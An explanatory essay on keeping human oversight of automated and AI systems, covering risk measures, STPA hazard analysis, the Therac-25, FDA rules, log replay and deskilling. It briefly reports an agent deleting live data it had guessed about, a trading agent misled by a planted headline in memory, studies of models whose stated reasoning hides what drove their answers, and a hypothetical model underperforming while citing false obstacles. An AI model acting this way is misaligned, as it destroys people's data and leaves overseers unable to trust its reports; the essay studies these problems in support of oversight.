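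The result applies only to the version tested, which may be replaced within months, and to tasks like those in the test. A single rate may also hide how an agent fails. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend checking whether the same input always gets the same response, whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, and how performance declines near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

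Importance measures can remain more accurate after a change of model than the error rates used to calculate them. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year to a company's live database, and one in 1,000 would destroy records. An engineer reviews every change but misses one in 20 of the destructive ones. When a destructive change gets through, the backup fails one time in 50. The company then expects 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 permanent losses a year, or one per century.

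If the engineer missed every destructive change, the expected losses would rise to 0.2 a year, so the review has a risk achievement worth of 20. If the backup never worked, they would rise to 0.5, so the ability to restore it has a risk achievement worth of 50. A new version of the agent that made half as many mistakes would halve all the expected losses but leave both ratios the same, so the company could keep its priorities without knowing the new error rate.

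That stops being true if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose it makes half as many mistakes but the engineer now misses half of them. The expected losses become 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 a year, five times as many as before. The company would therefore have to retest the engineer as well as the agent. Park and colleagues raise a similar concern about highly automated reactors, for which data from existing plants may not be valid.

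The FAA's approach to modified aircraft would suit this problem. The manufacturer must at least evaluate how a change affects the original safety assessment. It may conclude that the assessment still applies, or it may have to do new work. A company could likewise treat every new model version as a modification, even if the supplier calls it a minor update.

### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

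A risk assessment can rank only the actions that analysts have included in it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding actions they might have left out. The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the access token, the interface and the storage system all worked, so an engineer checking for parts that might break would not have found the danger.

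Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands called control actions and receives feedback about their effects. For each control action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

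- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it should not;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the action stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, they work out why each of these might happen and write requirements to prevent it. The analysis considers the worst case, so they don't need to know how often anything fails. It also requires them to look beyond the operator for the causes of an operator's mistake. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that safety at the Texas City oil refinery, which exploded in 2005, depended on operators acting correctly and on time, even though they had inadequate procedures and a control board that did not give them accurate information. An error probability for those operators would have depended as much on the control board as on the operators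 themselves.

### An agent with access to a live database

Suppose a car-rental firm lets an AI agent delete bookings more than seven years old, in batches, after copying them to an archive. The loss to prevent is the permanent disappearance of records the firm needs. The control action is the command to delete.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Old bookings remain, and the firm keeps personal data longer than the law allows | A monthly report on the age of the oldest booking |
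| Given wrongly | The agent thinks it is working on a test copy and deletes live records | A test login that has no access to live data |
| Mistimed | The agent deletes a batch before the archive copy is complete | A lock on deletion until a separate program has checked the copy |
| Ended at the wrong moment | The agent continues past the seven-year limit and deletes current bookings | A date limit in the database that the agent cannot change |

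The command is the same in every row, but whether it is safe depends on the circumstances. A rule based on the names of the agent's tools would have to ban deletion entirely or allow it in all four cases. The rows also differ in how easily the firm could recover from a mistake. The firm can delete an overdue booking the next day, but it may never recover one that the agent deleted before archiving it.

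Analysts would also apply the four questions to the engineer who supervises the agent, whose main control action is to stop it. The engineer might fail to stop the agent because no display shows how many records it has deleted. Stopping it at the wrong point could leave a batch half archived. Stopping it after the last batch is too late, and if the stop ends before anyone has found the cause, the agent can repeat the mistake. The answers show that the engineer has to understand how to tell a normal run from a bad one, what state an interrupted run leaves behind, and when the damage becomes irreversible.

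The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could come about. An agent might delete live records because, like the one at PocketOS, it has guessed wrongly what its command will affect and no feedback corrects it. So one requirement is that the interface display the database's name and the number of records affected before any deletion. If the agent might ignore this information, an engineer should have to confirm the deletion.

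### Recent uses on AI and autonomous systems

Several research groups have applied STPA to language models and agents since late 2025. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data from one tool can go next. For example, it could stop an agent that has read a medical record from putting the contents in an e-mail. The combination is meant to make certain unsafe actions impossible, whereas a monitor can only make them less likely. This suits irreversible actions, but someone must still foresee which data flows are dangerous.

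Other researchers use the method to study loss of control over AI systems. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines the case of a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It groups possible causes by whether they lie in the controller, the actuator that carries out its commands, the process under control or the sensor that reports back. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems and turns each hazard into a safety constraint that requires the system to stay out of that dangerous state.

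Some hazards that analysts find concern the user's abilities more than the machine's. Charnetzki (2025), in *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study*, lists scenarios for a language model that answers questions from a collection of documents. In one, nobody detects a poor answer, and in another, the user detects it but cannot correct it. Training staff only to spot errors would prevent the first but not the second.

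Analysts have also applied STPA to machines that move. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) examines a robot that assists with breast imaging, including hazards that arise when a necessary action is not taken. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method's steps to systems that learn by trial and error. Engineers cannot read such a system's rules from its design, so they have to reinterpret steps written for conventional components. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links unsafe control actions to a car-industry method for assessing hazards, which adds the risk measures that STPA lacks.

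To look for failures between people and AI, Larwood and colleagues instead trace each exchange of information in an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends a new landing order to air traffic controllers. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may then ignore the system from then on, or follow its advice without understanding it. Measuring the system's average accuracy would not detect either problem.

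These studies show that analysts can use such methods to identify plausible dangers in AI systems. Only years of operating records could show whether organisations that use the methods have fewer accidents. The results also depend on the analysts' diagram. Analysts who don't know that an access token permits deletion will probably leave the deletion command out of the diagram.

STPA can also produce more answers than anyone can act on. Waghmare and Sufi classified a catalogue of agent tools and found 203 with outside effects. Asking four questions about each would produce 812 answers, before counting the different circumstances in which an agent might use them. An organisation can start with the commands that could cause a severe and irreversible failure, then compare the expected losses with and without the human action meant to prevent it. If the difference is large, the organisation should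 keep people practised in that action, even if nobody has needed it for years.

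## Being able to explain an automated action

An engineer practised at stopping an agent still has to recognise when to stop it, which takes some understanding of what the agent is doing. The engineer may need to know why the system took a particular action, how it works in general, or where it stops being reliable, and can know one of these without the others. In 2021, for example, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the cause is easy to see afterwards from the moon's shape and colour. Yet engineers usually find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the system well enough to foresee them.

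### Testing an explanation

Writing for a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, proposed that an explanation should show how far a particular input influenced the result. It should identify the main factors, say whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or account for why two similar cases came out differently. Changing a factor makes the best test, because anyone with access to the system can make the change and see what happens. Prediction can also test the other kinds of understanding, as with the car-rental firm's agent that deletes old bookings:

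| What the person explains | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system did this now | Change one input, predict whether the action changes, then run the system | The engineer thinks the agent skipped a batch because its archive copy was incomplete, and predicts that the agent will delete the batch once the copy is complete |
| How it works in general | Predict its actions on many kinds of new case | The engineer sorts 20 unfamiliar bookings into those the agent will delete and those it will keep |
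| Where it stops being reliable | Pick out in advance the cases it is likely to get wrong | The engineer expects trouble with bookings that carry two dates, and the agent does make more mistakes on those |

The test cases need to be chosen carefully, because if the agent deletes 95% of the bookings it sees, someone who knows nothing about it can score 95% by always predicting deletion. A fairer test uses 20 bookings, half of which the agent will keep. Someone guessing at random then has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the action is irreversible, the firm has to run these trials on a copy of the system.

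Airline pilots would have failed all three tests for MCAS on the 737 MAX, since nobody had told them it existed.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger, because equipment on a turntable converts the beam to X-rays and absorbs much of it. If the strong beam fires while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives a huge dose. The previous model had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL left much of that protection to software on the Therac-25.

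*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw on 21 March 1986. She had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the screen, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and the problem was only a "treatment pause", which she could clear by pressing P for "proceed". When she pressed it, the patient, who had already felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help, and a second shock hit his arm. He died five months later. Simulations done after the accident put the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

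Nothing on the screen distinguished Malfunction 54 from a harmless fault. A sheet attached to the machine described it as a "dose input 2" error, and an AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The operator's manual did not explain the codes. Operators were used to malfunctions, and another clinic's machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses had been taught that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. The dose reading was also misleadingly low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The software gave no warning when the chambers were beyond their range.

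AECL's engineers could not explain the accident either. They ran tests for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then went through her actions with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. The operator had become fast with practice, and the malfunction appeared when she edited the prescription quickly, because the program could leave the data-entry stage before it had registered every change.

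Hager's explanation passed the changed-input test. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager told its engineer that the typing had to be fast. An earlier explanation had failed that test. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, where the operator had repeatedly pressed P, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not make it fail in the same way. The company modified the switches anyway and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The physicist at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that figure as a reason staff had not suspected the machine when a patient's skin reddened in stripes.

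A clearer message might have stopped the operator from pressing P, but it could not have protected the first Tyler patient from the first pulse, which lasted less than a second. A correct explanation at any time in the next three weeks would have saved the second patient from an overdose.

### The US rule on independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a US law, exempts a program from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The program must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. It must also support or provide recommendations to a health professional, work with medical information such as test results and treatment guidelines, and not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.

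The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance. The guidance is not binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's inputs, its method, the data behind it and its results in validation studies. The program should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. One of the FDA's examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time to review the advice, but the program still fails the last condition, partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables influenced the advice.

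The FDA says software for time-critical decisions cannot meet this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single conference paper from 2004. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison with the 2022 version, finds the policy on urgent decisions essentially unchanged. The FDA used to exclude such software under the condition about supporting recommendations, but critics objected that the law did not mention urgency in that condition. The new reason, lack of time for review, is easier to defend.

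Neither version defines "time-critical". The examples suggest a broad reading. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. It would be more exact to compare how long the review takes with how long treatment can wait. If the review takes ten minutes and treatment can wait six hours, the clinician has time for the review, however serious the illness.

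Software that fails a condition stays under the FDA's oversight as a medical device rather than being banned. The law in effect accepts either a clinician who can check the advice or a regulator who oversees the product. But it requires only that the software be intended to make the clinician's review possible, which doesn't ensure that a busy doctor will do it.

Covington notes that the guidance doesn't settle how newer products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could qualify. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is a consultation and changes no rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it has drawn hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's approach of judging risk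 by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

### The case for accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demands for explanation can harm patients. When the underlying causes are not well understood, he argues, choosing a system that people can interpret over a more accurate one leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium although it is still uncertain why it steadies mood, because they have evidence that the drugs work. London thinks they should judge software the same way. He adds that doctors are poor at explaining their own decisions, so it would be odd to hold machines to a higher standard.

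Durán and Jongsma, also on London's side, want more than a good test score. As Buijsman describes their position, a system is reliable only if its methods also fit what experts know, which already requires someone to know what the system bases its output on. On this view, a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces is unacceptable however well it scores, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

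Explainability may not require sacrificing accuracy, since studies cited by Buijsman find no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and that an accurate system helps nobody if they won't use it. Other philosophers argue that people are entitled to reasons for decisions about their lives, even if the reasons make no difference to the outcome, because without reasons they cannot plan around a decision or contest it.

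In the main reply, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what matter, but points out that the decisions people make with a system can be more or less accurate than the system itself. Suppose an opaque system gives wrong advice in 20 of 1,000 cases and nobody can spot the mistakes. An explainable system gives wrong advice in 30, but people who read its explanations catch 15, leaving 15 mistakes. If they also reject 1% of the 970 correct recommendations, however, they add about ten mistakes, and the total of about 25 is higher than the opaque system's 20.

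How irreversibility affects this calculation depends on how much harm a refusal does. An engineer who wrongly stops an agent from deleting a database loses a few minutes. In that case, the ten wrong refusals do almost no harm, and the explainable system causes 15 permanent losses instead of 20. But if the act is an urgent treatment, a wrong refusal may kill the patient just as a wrong treatment may, and London's argument still fully applies. So irreversibility strengthens the case for explanation only where refusing is safe and people can use the explanation to tell good advice from bad.

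The case for explanation is stronger outside the tested range. A system could be right in 98% of 1,000 test cases and wrong about all ten children among them. London's own examples support this point, because medicine has managed without knowing how treatments work but has still needed to know where they stop being safe. Doctors learned which doses of aspirin were harmful, and which patients it harmed, before they knew how it worked. They measure the lithium in a patient's blood because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one.

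Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that explanations take time and effort, which they think isn't justified if nothing can be done about the harm. By that reasoning, irreversible failures would be the least worth explaining. They allow that an explanation is also useful if it improves later decisions, as it would have in Tyler. But an explanation helps the person who suffers an irreversible loss only if someone had it before the act.

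### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In experiments, people given accurate advice have still made poor decisions. In one that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, by contrast, people relied too much on the system. Those with a system that was 85% accurate chose worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

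Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't help much. In another experiment, participants agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

The usual explanations tell people which inputs counted most or what change would have altered the result. In experiments, these explanations improved people's decisions little or not at all, and participants got no better at predicting the system's output for new cases. Buijsman concludes that these methods fail to explain the system, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether real understanding would help. Explanations can also do harm. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

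In a few more encouraging studies, researchers designed explanations that made the answer easy to check. People then relied less on wrong advice and performed better overall. In another study, which used reasoning puzzles, people who received only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. Many of these experiments used short, artificial tasks in which mistakes had little consequence, so they are weak evidence of how an engineer would behave before an irreversible deletion.

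They suggest showing the engineer facts to check, such as the database's name and the time of the last tested backup. A paragraph on why the agent considers the deletion safe may persuade the engineer without giving them anything to check.

An organisation can also arrange the work so that nobody has to explain the machine. Buijsman gives the example of a system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them, instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results. At one health insurer, software automatically pays straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without its help, so a person can give reasons to every customer whose claim fails. The same division suits irreversible actions. A machine may approve what the firm can later correct, while a person decides the rest on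 evidence they understand.

According to Chiodo and colleagues, each time a machine needs a person to answer a real question, the person learns something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several small ones. But they also argue that the more the person and the machine share the work, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

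Language models can give reasons for their answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers change an input to test whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they describe what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a reader could not have relied on detail as a sign that an account was faithful.

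Another 2025 study from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happened inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is a correct method that schoolchildren learn but not how the model had added the numbers.

Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Changing an input can test current models' explanations too. For example, a company could give a model coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If the model consistently did worse work for one purpose and its explanation cited technical obstacles, that explanation would probably be false.

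Despite these findings, a model's stated reasons can be useful, as when it mentions a hint, but they are hypotheses to test. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed what its command would affect. That may be true, but a model can produce a plausible confession as easily as an excuse. The record of its commands is better evidence because it shows whether the agent looked anything up before it acted.

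### Whether a proof can replace understanding

If neither people nor models can reliably explain how a program works, a mathematical proof may give people another reason to trust it. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely and proves that a program always has it. A second program checks every step of the proof, so nobody needs to trust or follow the author's reasoning. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of these proofs, which makes the method practical for more software.

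Such a proof is better than testing or an explanation for establishing the property it covers, because it applies to every case that meets its assumptions. Even thousands of successful trials cannot rule out a rare failure. If that property is the only thing that matters, the proof can remove the need to understand how the code works in general.

A proof about software can be narrow. Suppose one shows that single-threaded programs (those that do one thing at a time) built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Anyone who relies on the proof has to know these limits. They are written down, whereas most users of an AI system have no written account of where it stops being reliable.

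Someone also has to judge whether engineers proved the right property. A proof that Railway's deletion command removes exactly the volume it names would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent named the wrong volume. It would be more useful to prove that no deletion goes ahead without a recoverable copy elsewhere. That property concerns the ordinary software around the agent, so engineers could prove it without understanding the agent.

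Even a well-chosen property can depend on an assumption about the world. For the Therac-25, an engineer might have proved that the strong beam fires only when the switches indicate that the turntable is in the X-ray position. That proof would have assumed the switches were right, but AECL found that a single fault in their wiring could make the turntable's position ambiguous. A patient could still have received an overdose despite a correct proof, unless someone who knew the machine had asked what would happen when a switch was wrong.

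## Being able to reproduce an automated action

Fritz Hager could explain Malfunction 54 because he and the operator had made the Therac-25 produce it again. People can also reproduce a machine's work by reaching the same answer another way, or by doing the job themselves. For example, a physicist can replay a radiotherapy plan by running the same version of the planning program on the stored scans and settings. A second program can calculate the dose by an independent method. If the planning program is out of service, staff may be able to plan the treatment without it. A hospital can have any one of these abilities without the others.

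| Ability | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a decision from records | Uncertainty about what the machine did, and a repeat of the same failure | The first failure, because the replay comes afterwards |
| Reaching the decision by an independent method | A wrong result that nobody has acted on yet | Mistakes that both methods share |
| Doing the task without the machine | Losing the machine when the work cannot wait | Mistakes the machine makes while people still rely on it |

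### What a replay needs

Reviewers can replay an AI agent's decision only if somebody stored the exact versions of the model and its instructions, the settings, and the inputs, including anything the agent fetched from its own memory. They also need a record of every tool call with its arguments and result. A company that rents its model can record the version's name but usually can't keep a copy, so it may be unable to replay a decision once the supplier retires that version.

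*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI agents that trade shares and lists ten kinds of record a reviewer would need. No study kept all ten. The studies most often recorded the agent's stated reasons and confidence, which are weak evidence, and least often recorded whether the agent would make the same decision again given the same inputs.

An invented example in the survey shows why an agent's memory matters. On Day 1, a trading agent reads a doctored headline and stores the belief that the outlook for the chip maker NVIDIA is good. It buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5. Replaying the Day 5 order with only that day's news would leave out the cause. If the records include the stored belief, a reviewer can rerun the decision with and without it and see whether the order changes.

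*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that a reader could reconstruct from it. An entry showing that an agent deleted a storage volume covers the action, but if it omits the volume's name, nobody can reconstruct what happened. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in its own data, where the logs recorded the names of tools but did not reliably record their arguments and results. When the test program could not find a decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, and the records don't show which decisions were defaults. Some of the apparent agreement between repeated runs may therefore have come from these defaults.

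### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same request often gets different answers.

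The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. If it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, and the answer is 0. If it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), the answer is 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a much smaller difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output then follows from that different token.

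Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition changes from one request to the next. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send.

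The laboratory asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Both answers are true, but the same variation could occur when an agent chooses between two database names.

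When the laboratory replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with its own version.

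Customers of a hosted model usually can't make this change themselves. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control the hardware, which also affects the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the "seed", the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but doesn't remove differences in the arithmetic.

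### Exact replays and fresh runs

Developers can avoid the problem by also storing the model's answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a replay looks up the stored response to each request instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, the system compares the replay with the original event by event and reports an error at the first difference.

Such a replay shows what the agent received and what it did, but not whether the model would choose the same action again. An organisation needs to know that before it lets the agent continue, and finding out takes more than one or two fresh runs on a copy of the system. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports on 536 failures by teams of agents, each rerun three times from the step that people had identified as its source. The history before that step was the same every time, yet the failures did not always recur.

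When a failure is intermittent, a clean rerun is weak evidence that a repair has worked. If the failure recurs in 10% of reruns, three clean reruns in a row will happen 73% of the time even when nobody has fixed anything. It takes 29 clean reruns in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

Software around the model can also behave differently on a second run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed all the checks against the original. Also resetting the random-number generator before each step raised that to 68. Most of the discrepancies were only in what the programs printed, but in one case the same command got the same reply in two runs and changed the database differently. Anyone replaying an irreversible action should therefore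 compare what changed as well as what the system reported.

### Flight recorders and the EU's logging duty

Airliners carry recorders because a crew may not survive to explain what happened. US rules require the flight data recorder to store specified measurements, more than 80 on recent airliners, and to keep the last 25 hours of data. The recorder runs automatically and sits in a crash-resistant case. Investigators can feed the data into a simulation to test whether their account of the accident reproduces the recorded movements.

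The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a broader but vaguer requirement. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace situations in which the system may present a risk. The Act doesn't list what most systems must record, but for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

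A system could meet this duty and still record too little for a replay, because the Act doesn't generally require recording the model's version or the results of its tools. Six months may also be too short. If an agent deletes invoices in January and the accountants first need them in December, the log may already be gone. Aviation has had the same problem on a shorter timescale. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and overwrote the event, because it held only two hours of sound. An organisation should keep its records for longer than a failure could go unnoticed.

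It also matters who can change the records. In Ren and colleagues' invented example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Only the second figure comes from a source the agent doesn't control. Even when the records are complete, someone still has to find the cause. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by teams of agents in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

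### How independent a second check really is

Radiotherapy departments commonly have a second program recalculate the dose. This check suits irreversible failures because it happens before the first treatment. The physicist doesn't need to know how the planning program reached its answer. If the two doses differ by more than a few per cent, staff delay treatment until they find out why.

Stephen Kry and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of check in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, using more than 300 results from a US programme in which hospitals irradiate a model of a head and neck and the organisers measure the dose. A recalculation based on the organisers' own description of the treatment machines was 12 times as sensitive to unacceptable results as the hospitals' usual pre-treatment measurements. Neither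 method was good at finding smaller errors.

The recalculation was useful because it did not rely on the hospital's description of its machine. If a hospital measures its beam wrongly and enters the same measurement into both programs, the programs will agree on the wrong dose. They will also agree if the doctor prescribed the wrong dose. A second calculation would not have saved the Therac-25's patients either, because the prescribed dose was correct and the machine delivered a different one.

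Human checkers lose their independence more easily. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they observed, but only 36 of those (1%) got an independent one. In about 92% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be.

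For medicines that required a double check, the study found no significant link between checking and fewer errors. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work. At least at this hospital, a rule requiring two people rarely led to an independent check. Checking is faster if the first nurse simply reads out the answer to the second, and the record has two signatures either way.

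A second AI model that reviews an agent's work may have the same weakness. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that a person and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A simpler check can be more independent. Before the car-rental firm's agent deletes old bookings, the firm could run a database query to count the bookings more than seven years old. If the query finds 4,000 and the agent proposes to delete 6,000, the firm knows something is wrong without understanding how the agent chose which bookings to delete. A mathematical proof that a separate program verifies is also an independent check, but only of the property the proof states.

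### Whether doctors who use AI get worse without it

When no second method is available, people may have to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the study could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

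Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

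The study doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and may have returned to normal there after an unusually good period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

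Another result suggests that the patients or the working conditions changed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the AI helps at all, a loss of unaided skill cannot easily explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials performed worse than usual when the AI was off.

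Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they had the AI's help on other days, in which case extra training would do little.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

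| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse without the AI afterwards, but the result for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that a fall to about 23% remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that their study and the Polish one measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once the AI is removed.

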